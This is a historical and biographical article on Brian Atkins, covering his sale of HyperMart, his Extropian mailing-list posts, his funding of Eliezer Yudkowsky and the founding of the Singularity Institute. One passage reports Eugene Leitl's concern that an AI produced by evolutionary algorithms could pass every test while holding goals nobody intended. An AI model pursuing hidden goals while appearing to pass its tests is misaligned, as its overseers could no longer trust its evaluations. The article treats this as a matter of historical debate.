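# Brian Atkins: from web hosting to the founding of the Singularity Institute

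## Who Brian Atkins is, and how he built and sold HyperMart

Brian Atkins is an American internet entrepreneur who co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. He matters to the history of AI research because, in doing so, he put some of his money from an early internet business behind Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist then little known outside a small circle. The business was HyperMart, a free web host for small companies, which Atkins says he founded and sold in 1997/98.

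The circle was the Extropians, a transhumanist movement of the 1990s whose members gathered around the Extropy Institute and its mailing list. Transhumanists hold that people can and should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing. Many Extropians also looked forward to the Singularity, the point when someone creates an intelligence greater than human and people can no longer predict what will happen. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) traces the word to mathematics, where it marks the point at which a function breaks down, usually because it goes to infinity. In the Singularity, the function is the rate of progress. The Singularity Institute set out to bring about the Singularity by building an AI that could improve its own design. It took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2013.

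### The evidence that Atkins founded HyperMart

The evidence linking Atkins to HyperMart is his own statement. On 8 June 2000, two days before he turned 26, he was arguing on the Extropians' list with a correspondent who had chosen to live on a small income. The correspondent asked what Atkins was doing to further the cause. In *Re: Are you an extropian?*, Atkins (2000) replied with an account of his donations and investments, in which he wrote, "In my previous life (1997/98) I founded and sold Hypermart.net". He added that the site helped small businesses get started on the Web.

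The trade press of the time does not confirm this. When the Seattle internet company go2net bought HyperMart, InternetNews' *go2net Acquires Hypermart Business Hosting Service* (1998) quoted or named only one person, Russell Horowitz, go2net's chief executive. That November, Chang (1998) mentioned HyperMart as a recent acquisition in *TMF Interview With Go2Net CEO Russ Horowitz* but did not ask who had sold it. No known press report, company filing or archived HyperMart page names Atkins as the founder.

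His claim is still believable. The dates fit, since InternetNews reported the sale on 4 August 1998. He also made the claim under his own name on a public list less than two years after the sale, when a false claim would have been fairly easy to expose. But he was answering a challenge and had some reason to make himself look good. "Founded" also does not rule out partners, and Atkins did not say how much of the company he owned.

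### A free host for small firms

In 1997, a business that wanted a website could keep the site's files on its own computer, which took skill and an expensive, constant internet connection, or rent space on someone else's. HyperMart offered free space specifically for businesses.

The fullest description of what HyperMart members received dates from go2net's years as owner, when the network had passed 800,000 businesses. According to InternetNews' *Go2Net Offers Web Hosting Through HyperMart Partnership*, members could publish a site for free and either take a free site name or register their own domain. HyperMart also registered their sites with the popular search engines for free. The 1997 package may well have included less, but by the summer of 1998 HyperMart already offered the core services of free hosting for businesses and a subscription for members who wanted an upgrade.

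Income came from those subscriptions and from advertising. The evidence on advertising is again from the go2net period. In the autumn of 1999, E-Commerce Times described many of go2net's small-business services as free to users and subsidised by advertisers. It is not known how the income was split between subscriptions and advertising before the sale.

HyperMart could afford to host businesses for free because it could sell advertisers the combined audience of all its members' sites. In August 1998 it reported over 60,000 member businesses and over 200,000 unique users a day, which comes to a little more than three visitors a day for the average site. Hardly any advertiser would bother with a site that small, but HyperMart could offer all 200,000 people from a single seller. Each new member used some disk space and traffic but brought a few more visitors, so HyperMart needed more members,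 and free hosting attracted them. Some members would then grow enough to want the paid version.

The headline number of "member businesses" counts the firms that had signed up. It may not match the number that kept a working site, since a business with a free site loses nothing by abandoning it.

### The sale to go2net and the growth that followed

Horowitz had founded go2net in February 1996 and taken it public in April 1997. It owned several separate sites, including MetaCrawler, which sent a user's query to several search engines at once, and Silicon Investor, a discussion forum for people who traded shares. Go2net grew largely by buying companies, and Horowitz told Chang in the November interview, "We are a consolidator."

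HyperMart suited this plan. Its members came from about 175 countries, and around 400 more businesses joined every day. At that rate, it would sign up as many businesses in five months as it had since it began. Horowitz told InternetNews that go2net's sales staff and technical resources could sustain the growth and make money from it. The purchase also added to go2net's audience. Relevant Knowledge, a firm that measured web traffic, estimated from its June 1998 figures that the combined network was the 37th most visited site on the Web. The companies did not disclose the price.

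HyperMart kept growing after the sale. InternetNews' *Go2Net Plans E-Commerce Initiative for HyperMart* (1999) put the membership at more than 148,000 businesses in February 1999, with over 15,000 joining each month. This is roughly 450 new members a day since the sale, slightly above the pace HyperMart had reported in August, so the two sets of company figures are consistent.

By the end of April the total had reached 190,000. Later totals are a weaker measure of what Atkins had built, because go2net began adding members through acquisitions. InternetNews' *Go2Net Acquisition Spree Continues* (1999) reported that go2net had paid $23 million in stock for Virtual Avenue, another web host, and a business directory called USA Online. The deal brought in more than 85,000 businesses. Tech Monitor reported that the combined hosts were gaining over 1,000 members a day, and by the autumn E-Commerce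 Times counted more than 560,000 businesses on HyperMart and Virtual Avenue together.

The new owner also wanted the members to sell things. In February 1999 go2net announced a shopping cart that members could add to their existing sites, with real-time credit card payment, and a tool for building a complete online shop in a web browser. It planned to add a searchable catalogue of all the merchants and an auction area over six months. In a company survey, more than 75 percent of members said they had products or services suited to online sale, while just over 40 percent planned to be selling online within a year. Go2net's opportunity lay in the gap between those figures, which also indicates that most members had so far used HyperMart to be found rather than to sell. In April go2net agreed to pay $6.5 million in stock for the auction site Haggle Online, partly to draw more revenue from HyperMart,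 according to E-Commerce Times' *Go2Net Swallows Auction Site Haggle Online*.

### Why the payment was almost certainly in shares

The price is unknown, but the form of payment can be worked out from the reported accounting method. InternetNews reported that go2net was accounting for the deal as a "pooling of interests", a method American companies could use only under strict conditions.

At the time, a company could account for a merger in two ways. Under the usual one, the purchase method, the buyer recorded the acquired company at the price it had paid. Any excess over the value of the identifiable assets became "goodwill", and the buyer had to charge part of it against profits every year. For a young web host, which owned little besides some computers, nearly the whole price would have been goodwill. Under the other method, pooling, the two companies combined their books at existing values,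 as if they had always been one business, so no goodwill appeared. Pooling had an obvious attraction for a company like go2net, which often bought other companies and wanted to show profits.

The justification for pooling was that two groups of owners had combined their companies and now shared the risks of the whole, with neither group bought out. Sellers who took cash would not share those risks, so the rules allowed pooling only where the buyer issued its own voting common stock in exchange for at least 90 percent of the other company's voting stock. If go2net met the conditions in August 1998, HyperMart's owners received go2net shares for all or nearly all of their company. American standard-setters abolished pooling in 2001.

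Other deals of the period were also paid for in stock. In 1999 Yahoo told the Securities and Exchange Commission that it would issue common stock to pay about $80 million for Online Anywhere, and that it was treating the purchase as a pooling of interests. go2net also used shares for purchases before and after the HyperMart deal. In April 1998 it offered about 1.25 million shares, worth some $33 million, for Silicon Investor, according to InternetNews' *go2net to Acquire Silicon Investor for $33 Million in Stock* (1998). In December it paid about 385,000 shares, worth roughly $13.5 million, for the web-ranking company Web21, according to Masterson's *Go2Net Acquires Internet Measurement Firm Web21*. These sums indicate the scale of go2net's purchases, but they are poor guides to HyperMart's price because the businesses differed. Silicon Investor, for example, drew a substantial part of its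 revenue from subscriptions.

The missing figure is the number of shares go2net issued for HyperMart. The most likely place to find it is go2net's annual report for the year ended 30 September 1998, which covers the date of the sale.

### What go2net stock was worth afterwards

Because go2net paid in shares, the value of the sale depended on its share price, which changed a great deal. The example below follows $1,000 of stock from August 1998. It is only an illustration, because it is not known how much Atkins received or when he sold his shares.

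The starting price has to be assumed. The shares closed at $29 on the day before the Silicon Investor announcement in April 1998, and the Web21 deal in December valued them at about $35. A price of $30 is between the two and buys 33.3 shares. The true price in August could have been well below $30, as internet shares swung widely in those months. At $15 a share, every later value in the example would double.

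The share prices also need adjusting for a split. On 15 March 1999 Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, announced a large investment in go2net, and The Motley Fool's *The Evening News* (1999) reported that the share price rose $26⅜ to $113⅜. Yet in the autumn E-Commerce Times gave the 52-week high as only $99½. Both figures can be right only if go2net had divided each share into several smaller ones in between.

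A two-for-one ratio fits the share counts. In go2net and Vulcan Ventures' *Stock Purchase Agreement* (1999), the contract for Allen's investment, the shares outstanding, the options and the shares set aside for Allen's preferred stock add up to about 22.6 million. In August 2000 the internet company InfoSpace was buying go2net at 1.82 of its own shares for each go2net share. The Seattle Times' *Big Fish in a Web Pond* valued that deal at about $2.5 billion with InfoSpace at $29.81 a share, which implies about 46 million go2net shares. That is just over double the earlier count, and go2net had issued more stock for acquisitions in between.

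The share price available for spring 2000 is $51.31, which go2net used to calculate a fee in its *Form S-8* (2000), a registration of shares for its staff option plan. After a two-for-one split, the holding of 33.3 shares becomes 66.7, and the example runs as follows:

| Date | Price per go2net share | Shares held | Value of the holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1998 (assumed price) | $30.00 | 33.3 | $1,000 |
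| 15 March 1999 | $113.38 | 33.3 | about $3,800 |
| Highest price in the year to autumn 1999 | $99.50 | 66.7 | about $6,600 |
| Autumn 1999 | $58.06 | 66.7 | about $3,900 |
| 24 April 2000 | $51.31 | 66.7 | about $3,400 |
| August 2000 (1.82 InfoSpace shares at $29.81) | $54.25 | 66.7 | about $3,600 |

On these assumptions, a seller who kept the stock would have had between three and four times the original sum at most of these dates, and more than six times at the peak. Timing mattered a good deal, though less than the dot-com crash might suggest, at least up to the summer of 2000. InternetNews' *Go2Net Goes 2 InfoSpace* (2000) reported that the merger with InfoSpace closed that October. Anyone who still held go2net stock became an InfoSpace shareholder. Atkins had probably sold some of his by then. In his post of June 2000 he described himself as the owner of "many public and private investments",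 and he was spending most of his time looking for more.

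## From web hosting to funding the Extropians and Yudkowsky

Atkins's earliest known post to the Extropians' mailing list dates from 30 December 1997, seven months before he sold HyperMart. He posted again on 18 January 1998. Both posts end with a line inviting readers to visit HyperMart for free business hosting. This gives some support to his later claim to have founded the company, because he was promoting it before he had a sale to boast about, but an employee could have used the same line.

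### His first posts

In the December post, Atkins replied to a member who had recommended an essay in *Wired* by Virginia Postrel, the editor of *Reason* magazine. Postrel contrasted technocrats, who override local knowledge, with "dynamists", who see markets as a way to discover things no single person knows. Atkins agreed and asked when Extropy would "break out of this little group and go more mainstream". He thought it was a shame that the issue of *Wired* "didn't mention us once", so he evidently counted himself as an Extropian by then.

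In the January post, Atkins proposed a mailing list for Extropian investors. One member had suggested that the Extropy Institute, or a spin-off, should make sure that the necessary research got done, and was certain that many very rich people would pay for work on life extension and genetic enhancement. Howard Rothenburg argued that Extropians should pool their own money instead of relying on rich outsiders, because other large investors would steer the research towards different ends. Atkins said that many members were working on generating capital and could discuss on the list how to use it "once we acquire it".

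In June 1999, after the sale, Atkins wrote that he would like the US Constitution to include a right to life extension, since the Food and Drug Administration and other parts of government sometimes got in the way. He was less interested in the puzzles of true immortality, by which he meant immunity even to nuclear weapons and the destruction of the planet. Until people came close to that, he expected most of them to think of themselves as simply living longer. Yudkowsky had written earlier in the same thread that it was terribly sad for a race to grow so used to death. The two men were therefore in the same discussions at least a year before Atkins reported funding him.

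That August, Atkins joined a thread about an Extropian investment club. Robert Bradbury, another member, wanted a group that would go through news sources and company filings and publish its findings on a web page. Bradbury also asked whether anyone was already doing this, so he had not heard of Atkins's investor list, if it had ever started.

### A proposal to fund neglected research

By early 2000 the internet boom had made many people rich, which made the question of how to pay for research more pressing. In *To D. Brin* (2000), Atkins passed on a letter from Nick Cassimatis, an Extropian at the MIT Media Lab, to the Extropians on 22 March. Cassimatis complained that new internet millionaires were giving to the usual charities and did not realise that some very important science got nothing from the US government's multi-billion-dollar technology budget. He wanted an organisation that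 donors would think of when they wanted to support science, as they thought of the United Way when they wanted to help the poor.

Cassimatis suggested three forms it could take:

- A clearinghouse would list underfunded projects on a website, let people donate to the ones they liked and provide the nonprofit status needed for tax purposes.
- A foundation would collect money and let its board decide where to spend it, so that a donor could write a cheque and forget about it.
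- A philanthropic venture fund would invest in projects that might pay off. It could build up a huge endowment if some of them went public, but it might have to care more about profit than its founders would like.

Atkins did not choose between them. He wrote that an organisation that would "itself help get projects funded" would be good. He also thought that too little money was going into extending biological lifespans because of certain "taboos". He wanted funding for everything from extending the life of cells to better cryonics, the practice of preserving people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them.

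### What he reported in June 2000

Atkins gave the fullest account of what he was doing with his own money in a post of 8 June 2000, in which he also claimed to have founded HyperMart. He had spent the previous days arguing that an Extropian should do more than agree with Extropian ideas. On 7 June he endorsed a complaint by another member, Adrian Tymes, that people who give only moral support are offering lip service.

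The next day Atkins reported he had given $10,000 each to the Extropy Institute and the Foresight Institute, and hoped to give more soon. He was "now supporting Eliezer's AI/Singularity research indefinitely". He had also helped start a group in Atlanta for angel investors, who put their own money into very young companies, and he said it had helped many local startups. He said he might start another business someday, but for the moment he was content to earn money from his investments.

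The Extropy Institute ran the Extropians' mailing list, founded in 1991, and published the magazine *Extropy*. The institute's *Support our future* lists the conferences it held from 1994. The magazine had several thousand subscribers before it moved to the Web in 1997, according to *The Extropian Creed*, a 2000 essay by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. The Foresight Institute, chaired by Eric Drexler, promoted molecular nanotechnology, the idea of making materials and devices whose structure is controlled down to the molecule. It held conferences that brought together scientists in related fields. The Molecular Manufacturing Shortcut Group, part of the National Space Society, advertised one of them in its newsletter.

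Atkins's $10,000 gift was useful to Foresight but small relative to its budget. Foresight spent $404,000 in 1997, according to a figure Yudkowsky quoted, so the gift would have covered about nine days of spending. Atkins's support for Yudkowsky is harder to measure because he did not state an amount, and "indefinitely" could mean that he had promised to keep paying or only that he had set no end date.

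More broadly, Atkins and his correspondent were arguing about whether to earn money at all. The correspondent lived on little, partly to avoid paying federal taxes, and believed that time spent on research could be worth more than the money someone could earn in that time. Atkins agreed that important work often came from outside large institutions and said he was funding some of it, but he thought having more money was generally good. A person with money could move abroad if the government became intolerable, or stay and support organisations that wanted to reform it. Atkins intended to give away larger and larger sums as his investments grew.

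Atkins planned to give some money at once and much more later. A donor who waits has more to give if the investments do well, but the later gifts depend on the market. Atkins wrote his post about three months after American technology shares had peaked, and he qualified the promise with "hopefully".

### The Atlanta angel group

Atkins did not name the group he had helped start. The best clue comes from Allen Graber, another man who says he was a founder of HyperMart. According to his Tulane University mentor profile, *Allen Graber*, he "self-funded and co-founded" HyperMart and then helped start an angel group for technology companies in Atlanta in 1999. He also served on the first investment committee of a small fund for early-stage companies.

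The city, period and HyperMart connection match, so the two men were probably describing the same group. But the profile does not mention Atkins, and Atlanta was large enough to have more than one such group. No known source identifies him as a founder or member of the group Graber describes.

The profile is also relevant to who shared the proceeds of the sale. If Graber co-founded HyperMart, Atkins had at least one partner and presumably split the money. But if the founders funded the company themselves, they had no venture capitalists to share it with.

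### What Yudkowsky was asking for

Yudkowsky had been looking for people like Atkins since at least the spring of 1999. On 5 April that year, in *LIST* (1999), he announced a mailing list for "Singularitarians", people who wanted to bring about the Singularity as fast as possible. He set the launch for 11 April. The list's charter gives "Sunday, March 11th", but this must be a slip, since 11 March 1999 was a Thursday.

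The new list was a response to three complaints about the Extropians' list: too little talk about what to do now, too many low-quality posts, and nobody in the discussion with the resources to act. Yudkowsky wanted to pool the members' "time, brains, influence, and money." His first priority was to make the list attractive to internet tycoons, science-fiction authors and AI researchers. He hoped that poor enthusiasts would learn some pragmatism from the tycoons, and that the tycoons would pick up some of the enthusiasts' dedication.

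He approved each member himself and admitted that his standards would depend on supply and demand. Singularitarians had plenty of brains but not much money, so he was willing to let in "any random millionaire" who might be interested. He kept the discussion practical, with subject tags for business ideas and for offering or requesting resources. Members who wanted to debate ethics, or whether a given future was desirable, had to go back to the Extropians' list.

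There is no direct evidence that Atkins joined the Extropians, but he used their vocabulary in June 2000 when he wrote of giving to "extropian/singularitarian efforts".

Yudkowsky next proposed an institution that, unlike a mailing list, could employ people. In *The Plan to Singularity*, a long document with copyright dates of 1999 and 2000, Yudkowsky (1999) described how to build a self-improving "seed AI" that would start out less intelligent than a human and end up more intelligent than any. He wanted it finished by 2010, preferably by 2005, because he thought nanotechnology was the technology most likely to wipe out humanity, through war. Atkins was therefore funding both Yudkowsky, who wanted to develop AI before nanotechnology, and an institute that promoted nanotechnology.

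Yudkowsky did not think a private team could do all the work. He proposed a new programming language called Flare and an open-source AI architecture called Aicore, which volunteers could improve as they had improved the Linux operating system. Companies would use the early versions to make software cheaper to write, and their interest would create an industry around the project. A nonprofit "Singularity Institute" would pay for the first prototype and the final seed AI, and would let supporters make tax-deductible donations.

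He divided its growth into stages according to how much money it had, and warned that his figures might be wrong even in their order of magnitude:

| Stage | Funding | What the Institute could do |
|---|---|---|
| Skeleton | $1,000 to $12,000 | Obtain nonprofit status, appoint a board and apply for grants |
| Short term | About $100,000 to $1 million | Run one or two projects with at least two full-time developers, one of them Yudkowsky |
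| Mid term | About $10 million | Employ development teams and writers, hold conventions and rent central offices |
| Long term | $100 million to $1 billion or more | Pay for the whole route to the Singularity and for large-scale publicity |

The Institute could skip stages if a large donor appeared. Yudkowsky's example was Netscape co-founder Marc Andreessen offering ten million dollars.

Yudkowsky considered and rejected venture capital. He argued that a startup would take too long and probably fail. Investors would also insist on keeping the technology private, which would leave the project with perhaps ten paid developers instead of one paid developer and a thousand volunteers. They would want a profit, while he was trying to "bring about the end of the human condition". That ruled out the kind of deal Atkins was looking for as an angel investor. Atkins could still help by making money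 in ordinary companies and donating some of it, which he said he was doing.

Yudkowsky expected most of the early money to come from charitable foundations and wealthy individuals. Foundations usually fund a particular project that fits their own purposes. If none would fund Aicore, he was prepared as a last resort to build an AI that taught children mathematics, although he thought this change of focus would make failure considerably more likely. A donor who supported his research in general would spare him that choice, and Atkins described his own support that way.

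Nothing shows that Atkins made his decision because of the plan, and his own strategy fitted its timetable badly. Investments returning 10 percent a year take a little over seven years to double, so a donor who waited for that from mid-2000 would miss Yudkowsky's preferred date of 2005 by more than two years. Atkins could, however, fund the first stage without waiting, since Yudkowsky put its cost at no more than $12,000, slightly more than Atkins had already given to each of the two older institutes.

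## Co-founding the Singularity Institute in 2000

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins (then Sabine Stoeckel) and Yudkowsky incorporated the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence as a Georgia nonprofit on 27 July 2000, seven weeks after Brian Atkins told the Extropians that he was supporting Yudkowsky's research. This gave Yudkowsky the institution he had asked for. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a chronology that Issa Rice began, quotes the names and date from the Institute's own website.

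*Yudkowsky* (2005), a blogger's copy of Wikipedia's article on the Institute, gives the date as 22 July instead. The 27th, a Thursday, is more likely. A Georgia corporation normally begins to exist when the Secretary of State files its articles of incorporation, and 22 July 2000 was a Saturday, when government offices are usually closed. Perhaps the founders signed the articles on the 22nd and the state filed them five days later, but nothing confirms this. The Institute's first tax return gives only the month. The articles or the state's record of the filing would settle the question.

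Yudkowsky brought the ideas and took the title of Research Fellow. Brian Atkins contributed money and some experience of building a company, and by early September he was signing his posts as Director. Little evidence of Sabine Atkins's part survives beyond her name among the incorporators. According to the 2005 Wikipedia article, Brian Atkins and Yudkowsky had met on the Extropians' list and founded the Institute after long discussions about the risks and opportunities of smarter-than-human intelligence. They set it up in Atlanta, where Brian Atkins had helped start his angel investor group, and it stayed in the area until February 2005.

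### An attempt to build AI

On its tax return for 2000, the Institute gave its main purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", wording it used through 2006. Atkins was therefore funding an attempt to build AI. The Institute later became known, under a different name, for warning about AI.

Yudkowsky was even blunter in public. In September 2000 Natasha Vita-More, another Extropian, asked whether the Institute meant to do research on the coming Singularity or to "exercise a belief system". "Neither," Yudkowsky replied. "We're here to build the superintelligence." Atkins did not dispute this description, and added that John Smart, who ran a website about the Singularity, was working on the "other stuff", such as spreading ideas and eventually holding conferences.

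They wanted to build a seed AI. Yudkowsky, in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, defined this as an AI designed for "self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". Programmers would write a first version that could improve its own code, and each improved version would be slightly better at finding the next improvement. If each round made the next one easier, the AI could surpass human intelligence even though its programmers did not know how to write a program that intelligent. Yudkowsky was betting that the gains would not shrink from round to round and cause the AI to stall.

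Yudkowsky had published a design ten weeks before the incorporation. In *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, Yudkowsky (2000) told the Extropians that "the theory of general intelligence has arrived", but he also said the document was only the beginning. By January 2001 he believed he could build the seed AI on a Beowulf network, a cluster of ordinary computers. He argued that the brain needs so many neurons working at once because each one is slow, firing about 200 times a second. Much of what they do in a single step, he thought, is a sequence of operations that a fast chip could carry out one after another. He therefore cut his estimate of the computing power needed for human-level intelligence by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

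This argument made the project look affordable for a small charity, but it was poorly supported. When a list member asked for a write-up, evidence and preferably peer review, Yudkowsky answered that he was not making a career out of the argument and simply had to make his best guess. He had also dropped much of the plan he published in January 2000. In a note added after the founding, he wrote that starting an AI industry might be unnecessary and that the Institute did not currently plan to develop its AI as open source.

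### What "Friendly" meant

A program that can rewrite itself can also rewrite its goals, so giving it good goals at the start may not be enough. Yudkowsky used the term "Friendly AI" for designing an AI that would be benevolent and stay that way. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) described the features such an AI would need and analysed how its psychology might differ from a human's.

He argued that an AI would have no complex tendencies except those its programmers had carefully built in. It would not resent its makers or compete with them for status, as a person in its position might, but it would not feel empathy either. The programmers could not count on kindness to appear by itself as the AI became more intelligent.

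The founders may not have had all this in mind in July 2000. A return for that year would normally have been due in May 2001, and Yudkowsky released a draft of *Creating Friendly AI* on 18 April 2001, so the word "Friendly" on the return may reflect what the Institute wanted by the following spring. Timelines places Yudkowsky's realisation that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality between 2000 and 2003. But the plan to build a self-improving AI clearly came before the Institute.

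### What the early money paid for

The early money mostly paid for Yudkowsky to think and write. In January 2001 he listed what the Institute needed before work on the AI itself could start: tax-exempt status, a design detailed enough for engineers to use, money from foundations or individuals, and engineers willing to take the job. It had none of these yet. In April 2003 he was still telling supporters that the Institute needed "extremely bright programmers". The 2005 Wikipedia article describes Tyler Emerson, hired in March 2004, as its second full-time employee.

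In May 2001 the Institute released *General Intelligence and Seed AI*, a short book on where a theory of seed AI might begin. On 15 June it released *Creating Friendly AI* and a set of guidelines modelled on the Foresight Institute's guidelines for nanotechnology. In April 2002 Yudkowsky finished *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, a chapter for a planned book on general AI.

The Institute's main attempt to produce software was Flare, the programming language from Yudkowsky's original plan. The Institute launched the project on 23 July 2001 with Dmitriy Myshkin in charge. Flare was "annotative", roughly meaning that a program could attach extra information to its own code and data, which would be useful to an AI that had to study and change itself. Flare remained open source even though the Institute no longer planned to build the AI as open source. It is not known whether Myshkin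 was paid.

According to the 2005 Wikipedia article, the Institute quietly shelved Flare within a year, after deciding that inventing a new language to tackle AI showed ignorance of the underlying theory. Timelines dates the official cancellation to 2003. Both can be right if work stopped in 2002 and the Institute formally closed the project the next year.

### How much the Atkinses gave

No figure has been found for the Institute's income in 2000 or 2001, or for the Atkinses' share of it. The best early study of its finances, Brandon Reinhart's *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), examines its annual returns from 2002 to 2009, but Reinhart had no data for the first two years. He had no connection to the Institute and was deciding whether to donate. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists a return for every year from 2000. The first two returns should give the totals, but probably not the Atkinses'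 share, because American charities can usually leave donors' names out of the public copies.

By Reinhart's figures, the Institute was a small organisation that spent nearly everything it received. It took in more than it spent in 2002, 2003 and 2004, yet had only about $32,450 at the end of 2004.

Reinhart also found that the Institute paid Yudkowsky through research grants from 2002 to 2005. The Institute stated on its returns that, because he was also an officer, no public funds went into these grants. If "public funds" meant donations from the general public, somebody closer to the Institute was covering his pay. The obvious candidate is Brian Atkins, who said in June 2000 that he was supporting Yudkowsky "indefinitely". But the phrase could also mean government money, and Reinhart does not name the donor.

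The Atkinses are missing from MIRI's *Top Contributors*, updated in April 2026, which lists only people who have given $5,000 or more and want recognition. The couple may have preferred to stay off it. Atkins had given $10,000 to each of two other institutes, and it would be odd if he had given less to the one he co-founded.

The Atkinses are also missing from MIRI's list of its largest contributors, each of whom gave at least $500,000. The list is incomplete, because it leaves out the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which MIRI credits elsewhere with nearly $3.4 million, so their absence doesn't prove that they gave less than $500,000. The small balance at the end of 2004 is a better reason to doubt that they had given that much by then.

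### What tax-exempt status changed

On 8 April 2001, Yudkowsky (2001) announced in *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!* that the Institute had become a 501(c)(3) public charity and was "now accepting donations". The Institute was more than eight months old by then, and its earlier funding presumably came from the founders or people close to them.

Outside donors could now deduct their gifts from their taxable income. The top federal tax rate was about 39 percent, so a $1,000 gift cost someone who paid that rate roughly $610. Donors could save more by giving shares that had risen in value and that they had held for more than a year, because they could generally deduct the full market price and pay no tax on the gain. This suited the internet millionaires Yudkowsky had hoped to attract, although many of them had lost much of their fortunes by April 2001.

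The new status also gave the Institute a reason to eventually find many donors besides Atkins. A public charity of this kind normally has to get at least a third of its support from the public, and a large gift from one person counts towards that third only up to 2 percent of the charity's total support. New charities had several years to meet the test, so Atkins could pay for the start. A charity that still relied on a single donor after that risked becoming a private foundation, with lower limits on what its donors could deduct and stricter rules on dealings with insiders.

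### Founder or funder

Accounts of the founding differ on what to call Atkins. The Institute has generally named three founders. In its 2011 history, it credited "artificial intelligence researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins". Wikipedia's article of the time, which survives in a blog copy titled *Singularity Institute* (2011), has almost the same wording, so one very likely borrowed from the other. EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* also names all three. MIRI still does too, according to Longterm Wiki's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, last checked in March 2026, which quotes MIRI's history page as saying that Yudkowsky founded it "along with Brian and Sabine Atkins".

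The 2005 Wikipedia article named only the two men and left out Sabine Atkins. That was probably a mistake, because the Institute's own statement about the incorporation includes her and gives the surname she used at the time, a detail that seems to come from the original paperwork.

More recent accounts often call Yudkowsky the founder and say that the Atkinses provided the funding, and there is a good case for this. Yudkowsky announced his plan, *SITE: The Plan to Singularity* (2000), to the Extropians on 1 January 2000, nearly seven months before the Institute was incorporated. The plan already gave the Institute its name and purpose. Nothing shows that Atkins helped to write it, and his known contribution before July 2000 was money.

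Brian and Sabine Atkins worked with Yudkowsky to turn the plan for an institute into a legal body that could receive money and employ people. Signing the articles of incorporation alone is weak evidence of being a founder, since a lawyer can incorporate a company for a client and have no further involvement. But Brian Atkins was the Institute's director within six weeks and was discussing its work in public, so "co-founder" is the more accurate word for him, provided it is clear that the idea was Yudkowsky's. The case for calling Sabine Atkins a co-founder rests almost entirely on the incorporation and the Institute's own histories.

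## His work as the Institute's director

By 3 September 2000 Atkins was signing his posts "Director, Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence". The title probably meant that he sat on the board of directors, not that he was chief executive. Yudkowsky described himself in 2002 as both a Research Fellow and a Director, so the Institute had more than one director. According to Timelines, Yudkowsky told supporters in April 2003 that the Institute needed an executive director. Still, Atkins argued with critics under this title, and at least one of them treated the AI project as his as much as Yudkowsky's.

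### Reasoning or belief

Yudkowsky told Natasha Vita-More that the Institute was there to build the superintelligence, not to exercise a belief system. He argued that the purpose of rational debate was to choose a course of action, and that the Institute had analysed the question enough to know that its course was significantly more promising than any other.

Atkins quoted all of this, and his remark about John Smart was the only sentence he added.

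Neither Atkins nor Yudkowsky really dealt with the worry about belief. Yudkowsky replied that the analysis was finished, but he did not set it out, and a believer would also say it was finished. Atkins was more helpful on Vita-More's question about research, since his remark made clear that the Institute would leave the study of the Singularity to someone else. But he did not say who would work on ways to deal with a massive growth in machine intelligence, which she had also asked about.

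### The dispute with Eugene Leitl

Atkins had a longer argument that autumn with Eugene Leitl, a list member interested in molecular circuitry. Leitl had written about pre-emptive nuclear strikes on anyone close to building a world-ending technology such as "grey goo", tiny machines that copy themselves until they have consumed everything. It is hard to tell how literally he meant the strikes, but he did think the dangerous technologies were still decades away, which left time to work out how to handle them.

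On 29 September, in *Spock's dilemma*, Atkins (2000) compared the debate to a scene in the film *Star Trek IV*. Spock cannot get the exact figures he needs to take the ship back to its own time, and Dr McCoy tells him to make an educated guess. Spock decides that guessing is better than not trying.

The comparison works only if waiting is also dangerous. In the film it is, because Earth will be destroyed unless the crew returns. Leitl thought that the AI threat would not become relevant for two or three decades and that people could therefore wait for better figures. The obvious reply to him would have been Yudkowsky's fear of a nanotechnology war.

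Atkins then made the more practical argument that there were no "Turing Police" in the real world and that he did not see any developing. The phrase comes from William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*, where an agency of that name stops AIs from becoming too powerful. Atkins concluded that the temporary halt Leitl wanted would not happen, at least in AI, and asked whether Leitl planned to start an organisation to campaign for one.

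Leitl said perhaps there should be such a police force, but he was no good at politics. He asked Atkins and Yudkowsky to reassess whether they would end up with what they were trying to build, especially if they used evolutionary algorithms. These programs generate many variants of a design, keep the ones that score best on a test, vary those and repeat. The programmer chooses the test but does not write the winning design, and may not understand why it won. An AI produced this way could do well on every test and still have goals that nobody intended.

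On 2 October Atkins gave three answers:

- Leitl's own field might "open Pandora's box", because better circuits would also make dangerous AI easier to build.
- Others were a bigger worry. Hugo de Garis, a researcher who was evolving artificial neural networks, was only waiting for faster processors.
- The Institute had "no plans at this point" to use evolutionary programming.

The last of these answered the most specific part of Leitl's request, but "at this point" left the Institute free to change its mind. The answer also left the broader question open, because programmers who write every line themselves can still be wrong about what their program will do, particularly when it is meant to rewrite itself.

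The charge of inconsistency had some merit. Yudkowsky made it too, asking whether Leitl hadn't just said that nanotechnology labs should be nuked. Two days later Leitl accepted that his field carried the risk, but said people would need the hardware for uploads, copies of human minds running on computers. He thought uploads were almost the only thing that could save humanity in the long run, and he refused to be held responsible if others misused the hardware. Atkins and Yudkowsky could have defended their own project in much the same way, since both sides wanted to develop a dangerous technology that they thought people would need in order to survive, though they disagreed about which one.

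### Words that were not his

Most of Atkins's post of 2 October was a letter by Ben Goertzel, which Atkins had copied from SL4, Yudkowsky's mailing list on superintelligent AI and related subjects. Goertzel, whose company was developing an AI system called Webmind, wrote that he had no big concerns about an AI turning evil through its own motives and worried more about evil people using AI. He expected that Webminds might be able to rewrite their own code in a decade or so.

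Atkins forwarded the letter to give Leitl another reason to worry about people other than the Institute. Another member, J. R. Molloy, mistakenly thought Atkins had written Goertzel's opening lines and praised him for "getting realistic". Atkins replied, "I did not write that," but did not say whether he agreed with the lines.

Goertzel, at first an outsider, became the Institute's director of research in 2007, and Atkins was still on its board in early 2008.

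### Whether an earlier Singularity saves lives

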